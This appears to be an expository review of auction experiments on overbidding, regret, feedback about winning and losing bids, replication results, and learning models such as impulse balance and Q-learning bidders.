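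Regret with fixed weights doesn't predict the drop either, because a loser who could have saved a dollar has missed out on as much as one who could have earned a dollar. Turocy and Watson's explanation is that losing felt less like failure when losers also bought something and earned money, which reduced the weight on loser's regret. The results fit this explanation, but a weaker joy of winning would explain them equally well.

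Paying the losers is probably not enough to lower bids. Oliver Kirchkamp, Eva Poen and Philipp Reiss gave losers a payment in an otherwise ordinary first-price auction, and people overbid even more. How the task is described may matter more than the money. But Olivier Armantier, Charles Holt and Charles Plott tested a similar change of description in auctions where people sold assets of uncertain value, and found no significant effect.

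### Disappointment instead of regret

Loss aversion offers another explanation. In theories of reference-dependent preferences, people judge a result as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and losses weigh more than equal gains. Regret can fit these theories, and Filiz and Ozbay suggest that the loser's reference point may be the winning bid. In Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin's version, the reference point is what the person expected to happen, so a losing bidder feels disappointment.

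For the bidder with a value of 60 and two rivals who bid two-thirds of their values, a bid of 40 gives a 36 percent chance of earning 20. Because the bidder expects to win only some of the time, winning feels like a gain and losing feels like a loss. Each feeling is worth 0.36 × 0.64 × 20 = 4.61 on average, so if losses count twice as much as gains, the net loss from these feelings is also 4.61. Bidding 48 reduces it to 3.00, which more than makes up for the 0.98 fall in average profit. In this example, 48 is the best bid, the same as for the bidder with β = 1.

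Lange and Ratan (2010), in *Multi-dimensional reference-dependent preferences in sealed-bid auctions*, show that loss aversion predicts overbidding in first-price auctions with induced values. They warn that bids may differ substantially when the item is real. Bidders in the laboratory both pay and receive money, but someone who buys a picture pays money for an object and may judge the loss and the gain separately. We might then learn little about ordinary sales from high bids in the laboratory.

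*Auctions with Loss Averse Bidders* describes a test of this idea. The experimenters sold money and a real object in first-price auctions and in all-pay auctions, where losing bidders also pay their bids. The first-price auctions earned significantly more for both the money and the object. The paper interprets this as evidence that people judged the object and the money together, which makes the laboratory results more relevant to real goods.

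*Loss Aversion and Competition in Vickrey Auctions* explains that bidding one's value in a second-price auction is no longer a dominant strategy if bidders are loss averse and their reference points depend on expectations. Rivals' bids affect a bidder's chance of winning, and therefore what the bidder expects. In auctions for real items, equilibrium bids should also change with the number of rivals. Neither effect occurs in the regret model.

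The payment test counts against this kind of loss aversion as well as against risk aversion. Averaging ten auctions brings the payment closer to what the bidder expected, so there is less disappointment to avoid and less reason to bid high. This assumes that students thought about their average payment rather than each of the ten results on the screen.

Bidders can feel disappointment as soon as they learn that they have lost, but loser's regret depends on their seeing the winning bid.

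## Do bidders bid differently when told what they will learn afterwards?

A seller can decide before an auction what the bidders will learn after it. If people bid high because they dread loser's regret, promising to announce the winning bid should make them bid even higher, since losers will then find out what they missed. Bidders who bid high because of risk aversion, joy of winning or misjudged odds would have no reason to respond. Two experiments, published in 2007 and 2008, found that bidders did respond. Other researchers have since repeated the main comparisons with more people and found smaller effects or none.

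The experiments use three basic kinds of feedback. With minimal feedback, bidders learn only whether they won. With loser feedback, the losers also learn the winning bid, and with winner feedback, the winner also learns the second-highest bid.

### One auction and three announcements

Filiz and Ozbay recruited 96 undergraduates at New York University for the one-shot auction described earlier, in which groups of four bid on lists of ten possible values. Before taking bids, the experimenters announced on a separate page of the instructions what the bidders would learn afterwards. They promised minimal feedback to 28 people, winner feedback to 32 and loser feedback to 36. Since each person took part in only one auction, nobody could be reacting to regret from an earlier round.

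Filiz and Ozbay fitted a straight line through zero to each group's bids. Its slope is an average bid/value ratio that gives more weight to high values. The slope was 0.79 with minimal feedback, 0.77 with winner feedback and 0.87 with loser feedback, compared with an equilibrium benchmark of 0.75. Loser feedback raised bids, as regret theory predicts, but winner feedback did not significantly lower them.

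The effect would be valuable to a seller. With four bidders and values from 0 to 100, the highest value averages 80. If everyone bid at their group's ratio, the price would average about 63 with minimal feedback and 70 with loser feedback. The announcement costs nothing, while at equilibrium a seller would need two more bidders to raise bids by a similar amount.

Kagel and Levin later called the statistical significance of these results suspect. Filiz and Ozbay's standard errors did not account for each person having supplied ten of the bids. Katuščák, Michelucci and Zajíček (2015), in *Does feedback really matter in one-shot first-price auctions?*, reanalyzed the data with that correction. The gap between loser and minimal feedback was 0.093, with a corrected standard error of 0.031, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The correction does undermine Filiz and Ozbay's smaller claim that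 even people with minimal feedback bid significantly above the benchmark, because their ratio was less than one and a half corrected standard errors above it.

After bidding, but before the draw that settled the auction, the students rated how strongly they expected to feel various emotions, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (very much). Those with loser feedback imagined losing and seeing the winning bid, and rated regret 6.19 on average. Those with winner feedback imagined winning and seeing the second-highest bid, and rated regret 2.69 on average. Filiz and Ozbay conclude that people anticipate loser's regret but not winner's regret.

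But these two ratings concern different events, and people generally expect to feel worse about losing. The students with minimal feedback rated both events, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Expected regret (1–9) | Minimal feedback | With the other bid announced |
|---|---|---|
| After losing | 3.89 | 6.19 |
| After winning | 1.39 | 2.69 |

Both increases are more than three standard errors, based on the published standard deviations. People who knew they would see the second-highest bid anticipated more winner's regret than people who knew they wouldn't. The regret they anticipated was still mild, which may be why it had no clear effect on their bids.

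If anticipated regret drove the high bids, the students who expected the most regret should have bid the most. Among students who received loser feedback, the correlation between the regret rating and the average bid/value ratio was 0.26, which was not statistically significant in a two-sided test. Some other versions of the comparison gave somewhat stronger results.

### Why the announcement alone should make no difference

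As explained earlier, feedback should not change bids if the weights on regret are fixed. Regret theory therefore needs an extra assumption to predict these results, as Katuščák and colleagues point out.

Suppose a bidder values an item at 60 and bids 40. If she loses, the winning bid is equally likely to be 42, 51 or 70, so she will have missed a profit of 18, 9 or nothing, or 9 on average. With loser feedback, she will regret the exact amount. With minimal feedback, she will know only that she lost, and can regret only the average. Before the auction, the two prospects are equally bad, because in both cases she expects to regret 9 on average if she loses. The same is true of every other bid she might consider, so the promise of feedback gives her no reason to change her bid. (This is an instance of the law of iterated expectations, which says that averaging the averages gives the overall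 average.)

The extra assumption, which Katuščák and colleagues call the salience assumption, is that feedback changes the weights themselves. When a bidder knows she will see the winning bid, loser's regret becomes more prominent in her mind and β rises. Knowing she will see the second-highest bid does the same for winner's regret and α.

If people feel no winner's regret, the New York ratios of 0.79 and 0.87 imply β values of about 0.25 and 1.23. One line in the instructions would have had to make people care roughly five times as much about a missed profit.

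Loser feedback may not raise β. A loser who sees the winning bid may learn that they missed a bargain by a dollar, or that they never had a chance, which is a relief. Katuščák and colleagues asked students in Prague about both cases. Students with loser feedback expected a regret of 5.49 after a narrow loss and 3.95 after a wide one. Those with minimal feedback, who would not learn the margin, expected 4.53. Feedback seems to have made expected regret vary with the margin without raising it much overall, as one would expect if β had not changed.

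The argument assumes that people average correctly, but Engelbrecht-Wiggans suggested that a loser who doesn't see the winning bid may underestimate what they missed. In that case, feedback would raise bids by correcting a mistake.

### Four experiments in Prague

Katuščák and colleagues tested the effect of the announcement on 624 students in four designs, starting with the simplest. In the first, a student bid against a computer whose bid was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, so a bid of 40 had a 40 percent chance of winning. Nobody had to guess how a rival would react to the announcement. The second design replaced the computer with another student, and the third had groups of four students.

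In these three designs, each student bid on six values, one from each sixth of the range, after a quiz and a practice round. The quiz included questions about feedback, which might have made people think about regret. The fourth design removed this possibility by copying the New York procedure, with its short paper instructions and lists of ten values. Every session had equal numbers of men and women, and the experimenters used the same lists of values with each kind of feedback, so neither gender nor the choice of values could produce a difference between the groups.

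The table shows the slopes, with the New York data for comparison. The last column gives the effect of loser feedback compared with minimal feedback, with its standard error in brackets.

| Design | Benchmark | Minimal | Winner | Loser | Effect of loser feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One student, one computer | 0.50 | 0.706 | 0.711 | 0.691 | −0.015 (0.019) |
| Two students | 0.50 | 0.688 | 0.690 | 0.678 | −0.010 (0.019) |
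| Four students | 0.75 | 0.756 | – | 0.785 | 0.029 (0.026) |
| Four students, New York procedure | 0.75 | 0.807 | – | 0.812 | 0.005 (0.033) |
| New York original | 0.75 | 0.790 | 0.768 | 0.883 | 0.093 (0.031) |

None of the Prague effects is significant, and two have the wrong sign. The exact copy had 96 students in the two conditions, compared with 64 in New York. Katuščák and colleagues calculated that it had about an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of the original size, so on its own it could have missed one. Combining the two four-student designs, weighted by their precision, gives a more informative estimate: an average effect of 0.020, with a standard error of 0.020. This is compatible with a real effect of up to about 0.06, but not with one of 0.093.

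Including the New York data would raise the average for groups of four to about 0.04, which is still distinguishable from zero. But that average probably overstates the effect, because surprising first results are more likely to be published than dull ones, and first estimates of surprising effects tend to be too high.

The results of the two studies differ mainly for people with loser feedback, whose ratio was 0.883 in New York and 0.812 in the Prague copy. With minimal feedback, the ratios were close. Katuščák and colleagues checked whether the participants' backgrounds could explain the difference. About 70 percent of the Prague students were studying economics or business, and half already had a degree. But loser feedback had no reliable effect on economists or non-economists, on undergraduates or more advanced students, or on the 333 people who had bid in an auction outside the laboratory.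 Low stakes probably don't explain the null result, since a point in the four-student auctions was worth about $1.30, compared with 50 cents in New York.

The regret ratings suggest a better explanation. In the exact copy in Prague, the regret students expected after losing barely changed, from 4.02 with minimal feedback to 4.08 with loser feedback. In New York, it rose from 3.89 to 6.19. Bids also rose with loser feedback in New York but not in Prague. On this reading, regret could still influence bids, but announcing the winning bid does not reliably provoke it.

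Other answers from Prague give less support to regret as an explanation. Students who expected more regret did not bid a larger share of their values. In the third design, the experimenters also asked for ratings after the auction. Losers rated their regret at 3.50 on average with either kind of feedback, and their disappointment at more than 5. People may not separate the two feelings carefully, and nobody paid them for accurate answers, but the ratings fit the idea that losers are bothered more by not getting the win they hoped for than by having bid too little.

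The table also shows overbidding unrelated to feedback. With minimal feedback, pairs of students bid 0.688 of their values, far above the benchmark of 0.50. The regret formula gives this ratio if ρ is 0.45. With the same ρ, it gives 0.87 for groups of four, but students who followed the same procedure in groups of four bid only 0.756. The formula for risk aversion is identical, so neither explanation fits both groups unless people's weights or attitudes to risk change with the number of rivals.

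Ratan and Wen (2016), in *Does regret matter in first-price auctions?*, tested the announcement with people bidding against programmed computers. Revealing the winning bids made no significant difference there either. Ratan (2013) reported a similar result for one person bidding against three computers.

### A hundred decisions against computers

An announcement may have more effect on people who have already felt regret. In Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok's 2008 experiment, 80 Penn State students each made 100 bidding decisions against two computers that bid two-thirds of their values. The students kept the same value for 20 decisions in a row, and each bid counted in ten auctions, so each student saw the results of 1,000 auctions in under an hour.

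The experimenters independently varied whether students saw the winning bid and whether they saw the second-highest bid after each auction, with 20 students in each of the four combinations. The software also calculated and displayed the "missed opportunity to win" next to the winning bid and the "money left on the table" next to the second-highest bid. The table gives the average bid/value ratios, for which the benchmark is 0.667.

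| | Second-highest bid hidden | Second-highest bid shown |
|---|---|---|
| Winning bid hidden | 0.715 | 0.697 |
| Winning bid shown | 0.766 | 0.726 |

If seeing a bid makes the corresponding regret more salient, ratios should rise from the top row to the bottom and fall from left to right. They do in all four comparisons. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok report strong support for both predictions, but over all 100 decisions only two of the four differences were significant at the 5 percent level, even in one-sided tests. Among students who saw the winning bid, ratios were clearly lower for those who also saw the second-highest bid (0.726 against 0.766). Among the other students, the difference (0.697 against 0.715) could easily be chance.

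The comparisons are more convincing when combined, because two of the four groups saw each piece of information. On average, showing the winning bid raised the ratio by 0.040 and showing the second-highest bid lowered it by 0.029. Both effects are more than twice their standard errors.

Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok also worked out which regret weights would produce these ratios. With two rivals, the regret formula gives a ratio of 2/(2 + ρ), where ρ is (1 + α)/(1 + β). They could infer only relative weights from the bids, so they set α to zero for students who did not see the second-highest bid. They then used three of the four groups to calculate an α of 0.235 for students who saw the second-highest bid, and a β of 0.422 for students who did not see the winning bid and 0.637 for those who did.

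These weights fit the three groups by construction. The fourth group, which saw neither bid, provides the only test. For it, α is 0 and β is 0.422, so

ρ = 1/1.422 = 0.703, and the ratio is 2/2.703 = 0.740.

The actual ratio was 0.715. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok describe the prediction as well within a 90 percent confidence interval for this group, but with 20 students and the reported standard deviation, the interval ends at about 0.742, so the prediction only just falls inside. The prediction also rests on three averages that are themselves uncertain, so the miss is weak evidence against the model. The test was not demanding, though, because the model has three free weights and only one number was left to predict.

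The salience effect was modest here. Seeing the winning bid raised β by about half, whereas a fivefold increase was needed to explain the New York bids.

Laboratory auctions usually reveal only the winning bid, and Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok suggest that this might explain why people overbid in them. It can explain at most part of the overbidding, because their own students bid 0.715 when they saw neither bid, about three standard errors above the benchmark, and the pairs in Prague overbid heavily with minimal feedback.

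Bids were lowest among students who saw only the second-highest bid and highest among those who saw only the winning bid. If students had simply learned faster with more information, those who saw both bids should have ended up closest to the benchmark, and those who saw neither should have stayed furthest above it. The results therefore rule out a general improvement with better information. They don't establish that students anticipated regret, since students may just have raised their bids after missing a bargain and lowered them after paying too much.

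There are signs that bidders react to experience in this way. The bids of students who saw only the second-highest bid fell significantly over the 20 decisions with the same value, while the other groups showed no significant decline. When Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok ran informal auctions with executive MBA students, many mentioned the danger of missing a profit, but hardly anyone thought beforehand about paying more than they needed to win. People may have to overpay a few times before they start to mind it. Several other repeated-auction experiments also found that feedback changed bids in later rounds but not in the first.

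The effect of showing bidders the winning bid also appears to depend on the procedure. In their 2009 experiment, Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok paid some students for a single auction per decision. For these students, showing the second-highest bid still lowered bids, but showing the winning bid, which can reveal a missed opportunity, had no significant effect.

### Four more runs

Davis, Flicker and colleagues (2023) selected the 2008 experiment as one of ten to replicate in *A Replication Study of Operations Management Experiments in Management Science*, a large project whose authors included Katok. Long and Tong's *Replication Report for "Regret and Feedback Information in First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions"* describes four new runs, two at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and two at Cornell University. The pandemic had interrupted laboratory work, so each university first ran the experiment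 online and then, because the result was not significant, repeated it in person. The teams discarded an earlier online attempt after discovering that the software had displayed the wrong second-highest bid.

They repeated only the comparison between students who saw the winning and second-highest bids and students who saw just the winning bid, which tests whether adding the second-highest bid lowers bids. The p-values are from one-sided tests.

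| Run | Students | Winning bid only | Both bids | Gap | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 0.766 | 0.726 | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| Wisconsin, online | 69 | 0.742 | 0.727 | 0.015 | 0.216 |
| Cornell, online | 66 | 0.748 | 0.725 | 0.023 | 0.115 |
| Wisconsin, in person | 67 | 0.744 | 0.726 | 0.018 | 0.120 |
| Cornell, in person | 66 | 0.746 | 0.712 | 0.033 | 0.045 |

The gap is significant in only one of the four runs, but it has the predicted sign in all of them, and the runs are similar enough to combine. Weighting each by its precision gives an average gap of 0.021, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.004 to 0.039. The effect therefore seems to be real and about half as large as the original estimate.

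Each run was too small to detect the gap reliably. The teams had chosen sample sizes that gave them a 90 percent chance of detecting a gap of 0.040. If the true gap is 0.021, a run of this size produces a significant result only about a third of the time, so the one success in four runs is roughly what they should have expected.

As in Prague, the new results differ from the original mainly in the group that saw only the winning bid. Students who saw both bids bid much as before, with ratios between 0.712 and 0.727, but those who saw only the winning bid averaged about 0.745 instead of 0.766. In both original studies, the group that should have felt the most loser's regret may have bid unusually high by chance.

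The replication included no comparison between students who saw the winning bid and students who did not, so half of the 2008 result, that loser feedback raises bids under this procedure, still depends on the original 80 students. The claim about winner's regret has better support. Filiz and Ozbay could not detect winner's regret in a one-shot auction, and in Prague winner feedback changed the ratio by no more than 0.005 in either design that included it.

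### Should a seller hide the losing bids?

The US government publishes the losing bids in many of its auctions, including sales of offshore mineral rights. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok think this policy may be expensive. In their experiment, prices were 3 to 5 percent lower when students saw the losing bids, a difference that would amount to a lot of money in federal sales. They see their results as further support for keeping losing bids secret.

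If a seller already announces the winning bid, publishing the others too seems to lower bids, but by less than first estimated. In the original experiment, students bid about 5 percent less when they were told they would also see the second-highest bid. In the four replications, the estimated reduction was about 3 percent, and it could be as small as half a percent.

Even 3 percent would be worth having, but offshore lease auctions differ greatly from this experiment. The students knew exactly what the item was worth to them, bid against computers, and earned about $13 from 1,000 auctions. Oil companies bid for tracts of uncertain value and can learn something about their rivals' beliefs from the losing bids. Such information could raise or lower later bids for reasons unrelated to regret. The software also calculated the money left on the table after every auction and showed it to the student,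 which is a stronger reminder than a published list of bids.

On this evidence, a seller with one item can expect even less from loser feedback. Katuščák and colleagues calculated the average price in each Prague design from every possible grouping of the students and their values. Loser feedback raised the average price from 63.20 to 64.58 in the third design, but lowered it from 68.11 to 66.74 in the exact copy of the New York procedure. Neither difference was significant. Announcing the winning bid costs little, so a seller could reasonably try it, but these results give little reason to expect the 10 percent increase that the New York bids implied.

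Bids may depend on what losers get as well as what they learn. In Turocy and Watson's experiment, people bid less aggressively when losers could buy the item elsewhere at a fixed price.

A seller who holds many auctions can also choose what bidders see of past sales. Katuščák, in *How to Boost Revenues in First-Price Auctions?*, describes an experiment with pairs of bidders in which publishing only the past winning bids led to higher bids and revenue in the long run than publishing all the bids. The proposed explanation is that some bidders naively treat the winning bids as typical of what a rival will bid, although each winning bid is the higher of two.

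A simple case shows how much this mistake could matter. Suppose values are uniform from 0 to 100 and everyone has been bidding half of their value, the equilibrium with two bidders. A bid of b then beats the rival with probability b/50, but it beats a past winning bid with probability (b/50)². A naive bidder uses the second figure and maximizes

(v − b) × b²,

which gives b = 2v/3. Someone with a value of 60 would bid 40 instead of 30, as if there were two rivals instead of one.

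This mistake might also explain part of the gap in the 2008 experiment, because students who saw only winning bids had a misleading sample of the competition. The gap was 0.040 among students who saw their chance of winning before confirming each bid, which should have corrected any false impression, and 0.057 among the 49 who did not see it. The difference between the two gaps is small enough to be chance. A gap remained even when students knew their odds, which suggests that naive beliefs are not the whole explanation.

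## Can simple learning rules produce the same bids?

Bidders who react only to their last result could respond to feedback without anticipating regret. A computer can follow the same rule. If the rule produces the bids seen in experiments, those bids are weak evidence of anticipated regret.

### When feedback starts to matter

A bidder who foresees regret should respond to a promise of feedback in the very first auction, while one who only reacts to results can't respond until seeing some. Repeated auctions can therefore help to tell the two apart.

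Ockenfels and Selten (2004), in *Impulse Balance Equilibrium and Feedback in First Price Auctions*, found that sellers earned less when bidders saw the losing bids. Pezanis-Christou and Wu (2018), in *A non-game-theoretic approach to bidding in first-price and all-pay auctions*, describe the design and reanalyze the data. The 96 subjects bid in pairs over 28 blocks of five auctions. Each subject received a new value at the start of a block and kept it for all five auctions, against changing rivals. Half the subjects had loser feedback, and the other half had full feedback, meaning they saw both bids after every auction. The reanalysis implies a typical bid/value ratio of 0.58 with loser feedback and 0.49 with full feedback, compared with a benchmark of 0.50. At those ratios, full feedback would lower the average price by about 15 percent.

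Mark Isaac and James Walker had reported a similar gap in 1985 for groups of four who stayed together for 25 auctions. Pezanis-Christou and Wu's estimates for that experiment imply ratios of 0.88 when losing bids were hidden and 0.84 when they were shown, compared with a benchmark of 0.75. Showing the losing bids removed the overbidding in pairs but only part of it in groups of four.

The evidence on when the feedback effect appears is less consistent. Katuščák and colleagues (2013) list three repeated-auction experiments, including Ockenfels and Selten's, in which feedback had no effect in the first round. They also mention two in which a gap seems to be present from the start, although nobody tested it. These are Isaac and Walker's experiment and the 2008 experiment by Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok. The graph from the 2008 experiment, however, does not show what students did before they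 had any experience. Its first point averages each student's first decision at each of five values, and students had already seen the results of 200 auctions by the time they reached their second value.

Factors other than learning could also explain the gap in later rounds. Isaac and Walker suspected implicit collusion, which is plausible in fixed groups whose members can see who bid what. Ockenfels and Selten thought people cared how they were doing relative to their rival. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok tested this in a pilot study by replacing one bidder in each of Ockenfels and Selten's pairs with a computer that repeated that person's bids. People did not bid significantly differently against the computer, so having a human rival may not matter much.

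### Learning from a miss

Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker proposed learning direction theory in 1986. Its standard illustration is an archer who misses a tree on the left and aims further to the right next time. A bidder in a first-price auction can draw similar lessons:

- After a win, a lower bid might have been enough, so the next bid should tend to be lower.
- After a loss at a price below the bidder's value, a higher bid would have made a profit, so the next bid should tend to be higher.
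- After a loss at a price above the bidder's value, there is nothing to correct.

The theory predicts only the direction of a change, and only that people will move in that direction more often than chance would produce.

Neugebauer and Selten (2002), in *Individual Behavior of First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions*, tested a simple learning rule on 174 students in Bari, Italy, who had never been in an auction experiment. Each student bid in 100 auctions against two to eight computers. The item was always worth 100 to the student, and the students knew that the computers' bids were random numbers between 0 and 100. A risk-neutral or risk-averse bidder should choose one bid here and keep to it.

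Students changed their bids 87 percent of the time. With loser feedback, they raised 65 percent of their bids after a loss and lowered 22 percent. After a win, they lowered 59 percent and raised 27 percent.

These figures overstate the evidence for learning, because even random bidding would partly fit the theory. A high random bid is likely to win, and the next bid is likely to be lower, as the theory predicts after a win. Neugebauer and Selten therefore shuffled the order of the computers' bids 1,000 times for each student and counted how often the student's actual changes would have fitted the shuffled results. For 92 percent of the students, the changes fitted the real results better than the shuffled ones, by an average of 18 percentage points.

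The table gives the average bids. The figures in brackets are predictions from a theory explained below.

| Bidders | Benchmark | Minimal feedback | Loser feedback | Full feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.7 | 70.2 (60.5) | 73.7 (70.5) | 69.6 (65.3) |
| 4 | 75.0 | 76.3 (71.5) | 77.9 (79.2) | 73.7 (73.4) |
| 5 | 80.0 | 76.9 (77.8) | 85.8 (84.0) | 74.3 (78.4) |
| 6 | 83.3 | 80.3 (81.8) | 88.2 (86.9) | 85.0 (81.8) |
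| 9 | 88.9 | 81.2 (88.2) | 89.7 (91.6) | 86.3 (87.7) |

With loser feedback, the average bid was above the benchmark in groups of every size. Neugebauer and Selten say that bids were below it with the other two kinds of feedback, but the table shows this only for some group sizes. Feedback had a significant effect only in groups of five or more. First bids did not differ significantly between the three kinds of feedback, and three-quarters of them were below the benchmark.

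Neugebauer and Selten's explanation is that loser feedback gives clearer information to losers than to winners. A loser sees exactly what bid would have won, while a winner knows only that a lower bid might have won. If people respond more reliably to the clearer information, their bids will drift upward. But students raised their bids only slightly more often after losses with loser feedback (65 percent) than with minimal feedback (60 percent).

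### Where the bids should settle

Impulse balance theory also predicts where this process will end. It assumes that every miss pushes the next bid up or down, and it calls this push an impulse. Winning creates a downward impulse equal to the difference between the winning bid and the second-highest bid. Losing at a price below the bidder's value creates an upward impulse equal to the missed profit. Regret theory uses the same amounts for winner's and loser's regret. Impulse balance theory predicts that bids will settle near the point where the average upward and downward impulses are equal.

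Suppose a bidder has a value of v and faces one rival, whose bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. A bid of b wins with probability b/100 and then leaves b/2 on the table on average, so the average downward impulse is b²/200. The bid loses to a rival bid between b and v with probability (v − b)/100, and the missed profit is then (v − b)/2 on average. The average upward impulse is therefore (v − b)²/200. The two are equal when

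(v − b)² = b², which gives b = v/2.

For a bidder with a value of 60, a bid of 40 produces a downward impulse of 8 and an upward impulse of 2, so the bid should tend to fall. A bid of 20 produces the reverse. Both impulses are 4.50 at a bid of 30, which is also the benchmark bid.

People may respond less strongly to money left on the table than to a missed profit. If they give it a relative weight of q, the condition becomes (v − b)² = qb², and the balance point is

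b = v/(1 + √q).

With q = ¼, the bidder with a value of 60 bids 40, the same as a risk-averse bidder with ρ = 0.5 or a bidder with β = 1 who feels no winner's regret. In an auction with one rival, √q has the same effect as ρ in the earlier formulas. A person who only reacts to results can therefore bid exactly the same as one who is averse to risk or regret.

The bracketed predictions for full feedback come from the same calculation with more rivals. When the item is worth 100 and b is the bid as a fraction of that, the balance condition for N bidders is

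1 − N × b^(N − 1) + (N − 2) × b^N = 0.

With three bidders the solution is 0.653, slightly below the benchmark.

With minimal or loser feedback, people can't measure the size of every miss, so Neugebauer and Selten assume that they count misses instead. If each win lowers the bid as much as each loss raises it, the bid settles where the bidder wins half of the auctions. This leads to overbidding, because a bidder at the benchmark wins only 44 percent of auctions with three bidders and 39 percent with nine.

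This works well for loser feedback. The predictions miss the five averages by 1.9 on average, compared with 4.3 for the benchmark, and the estimated weights on wins and losses are almost equal. With full feedback, the predictions are about as accurate as the benchmark (average misses of 2.7 and 2.8). With minimal feedback, they are worse than the benchmark, even though Neugebauer and Selten chose the weight to fit the data. The weight on a win had to be 1.74 times the weight on a loss, and they admit they have no idea why. The theory gives the same counting rule for minimal and loser feedback, so only this unexplained weight can account for the difference in bids, which is the main result of the experiment.

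Neugebauer and Selten also report that, for 54 percent of students, the balance point was closer to their bids than either the benchmark or the bid of a slightly risk-averse person. This comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the middle of three predictions can only be closest for students whose bids fall in a narrow range, and the middle prediction came last in all three conditions.

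Another difficulty is that small changes in the definition of an impulse move the balance point. Pezanis-Christou and Wu measure a bid's distance from the highest rival's value instead of from that rival's bid. With equal weights, the balance point is then the average of the highest rival value, given that it is below the bidder's own. This average equals the benchmark for any number of bidders.

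In Ockenfels and Selten's version, both bidders in a pair balance impulses. If values are uniform from 0 to 100 and each bidder bids a fraction a of their value, the average money left on the table is 100a/6 per person, and the average missed profit is 100(1 − a)²/6. With equal weights, these balance when a is about 0.38, well below the benchmark of 0.50.

The same bids therefore imply different weights in different versions. For the ratios of 0.58 and 0.49, Pezanis-Christou and Wu estimate that money left on the table had a weight of 0.53 with loser feedback and 1.07 with full feedback. The condition for two balancing bidders gives about 0.31 and 0.53. In both versions, the weight was 1.7 to 2 times as high when people saw the losing bids.

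### Why practice doesn't cure the takeover game

Impulse balance has had more success with the takeover game, in which every positive bid loses money on average but people keep bidding about half the highest possible value. Cursed equilibrium explains why someone might bid this way at first, but not why they continue after dozens of losses.

In *Learning Direction Theory and the Winner's Curse*, Selten, Abbink and Cox (2001) had 54 students at the University of Bonn play the game for 100 rounds. After each round, students saw what the company was worth to its owner, even if their bid had failed. The lowest possible value was 1, 11 or 21, depending on the game, and the highest was always 99. Bids did not move noticeably toward the best bid in any of the three games, though they fell slightly when the lowest value was 1.

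Suppose someone bids 50. If the company is worth 80 to its owner, a higher bid would have made a profit, and if it is worth 20, a lower bid would have bought it for less. Each lesson is correct for the round just played, but together they push bids toward the middle of the range instead of toward zero. Charness and Levin's card players reacted in the same way.

With values from 0 to 100, a bid of b exceeds the company's value to its owner by b²/200 on average. Selten and colleagues count an actual loss a second time, because people are especially sensitive to losses, and this adds b²/300. The missed profit averages (10,000 − b²)/400. The impulses balance when

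b²/200 + b²/300 = (10,000 − b²)/400,

which gives a bid of about 48. Without the extra weight on losses, it would be about 58, so the prediction depends a good deal on that choice.

Not every student learned from misses. Selten and colleagues sorted the students by their most common bid. Ten usually made the best bid, and 15 others seemed to follow another fixed principle, such as never risking a loss or always bidding 99. The remaining 29 were "adapters", whom the theory is supposed to describe. The table compares their bids with the balance point and the bid of a fully cursed buyer.

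| Lowest value | Best bid | Fully cursed bid | Balance point | Adapters' average bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 38 | 48.2 | 44.5 |
| 11 | 21–22 | 46 | 57.0 | 54.7 |
| 21 | 41–42 | 55 | 65.2 | 64.1 |

The paper gives the first balance point as 44.5, the same as the adapters' average, but its own equation gives 48.2. The corrected figure is a little more than one standard error from the average, so the fit is still good. Cursed equilibrium fits worse, because the adapters bid more than even a fully cursed buyer would. The comparison somewhat favors impulse balance, since it leaves out nearly half of the students.

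Instruction seems to have helped more than experience. Of the 15 students who had taken a course in game theory, seven usually made the best bid, compared with three of the 36 who said they had not.

### Programs that learn to bid

A simple program can produce bids like the adapters'. Selten and colleagues describe a process in which the bid can only move one step at a time, say from 45 to 40 or 50. The chances of moving up and down are proportional to the average upward and downward impulses, respectively, at the current bid.

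They prove that such a process spends more time at the balance point than anywhere else. In the long run, the bid must move from 40 to 45 as often as it moves from 45 to 40. If a bid of 40 is more likely to rise to 45 than a bid of 45 is to fall to 40, the bid must be 45 more often than it is 40. The same holds for each pair of neighboring bids up to the balance point, and the reverse holds above it. The program therefore overpays in the takeover game indefinitely, even though it has no preferences and no beliefs about the seller.

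A reinforcement learning program tends to repeat bids that have earned high profits, so its next bid depends on what its past bids earned and not on what other bids would have earned. If it tried every bid often enough in the takeover game, it would learn to bid near zero, where the average profit is highest. Learning from experience therefore doesn't always lead to the winner's curse. People's bids resemble those of a program that compares each result with what other bids would have earned.

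In a first-price auction against rivals with fixed bidding rules, a program that tracks the average profit from each bid should eventually settle near the benchmark, whatever feedback it receives. Seeing the other bids would not change the best bid, but it would speed up learning, because the program could calculate what every possible bid would have earned.

The learning may still be slow, because small bidding errors reduce profits so little that luck can easily hide the difference. Genetic algorithms, for example, keep a population of bidding rules, copy the profitable ones and make random changes to the copies. A poor rule that earns almost as much as a good one can therefore survive for a long time. In 1995, James Andreoni and John Miller let genetic algorithms bid in several kinds of auction and concluded that this sort of adaptive learning could reproduce bidding patterns found in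 experiments with people.

When rivals are also learning, feedback can change the bids they settle on. In 2022 Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz studied auctions between programs that used Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning. In first-price auctions with no extra feedback, the programs learned to bid well below the item's value, as if they had agreed to keep the price down. This didn't happen in second-price auctions. When the programs were also told the lowest bid that would have won, they bid more competitively in first-price auctions.

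That information amounts to full feedback, since losers learn the winning bid and winners learn the second-highest bid. People don't respond to it as the Q-learning programs did. In Bari, full feedback produced lower average bids than minimal feedback in groups of three, four and five, but higher ones in groups of six and nine. In Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok's experiment, bids were about the same with either kind of feedback. The programs also started differently from the students, by bidding too low.

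Learning programs can also bid too low without anything resembling collusion. *Time-Varyingness in Auction Breaks Revenue Equivalence* (Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe, 2026) considers bidders whose values come from a range that keeps changing. In a second-price auction, they can ignore the changes and bid their values. In a first-price auction, the equilibrium bid depends on the lowest possible value, which they have to estimate. They adjust the estimate in whatever direction would raise their expected profit, but it always lags behind the true minimum.

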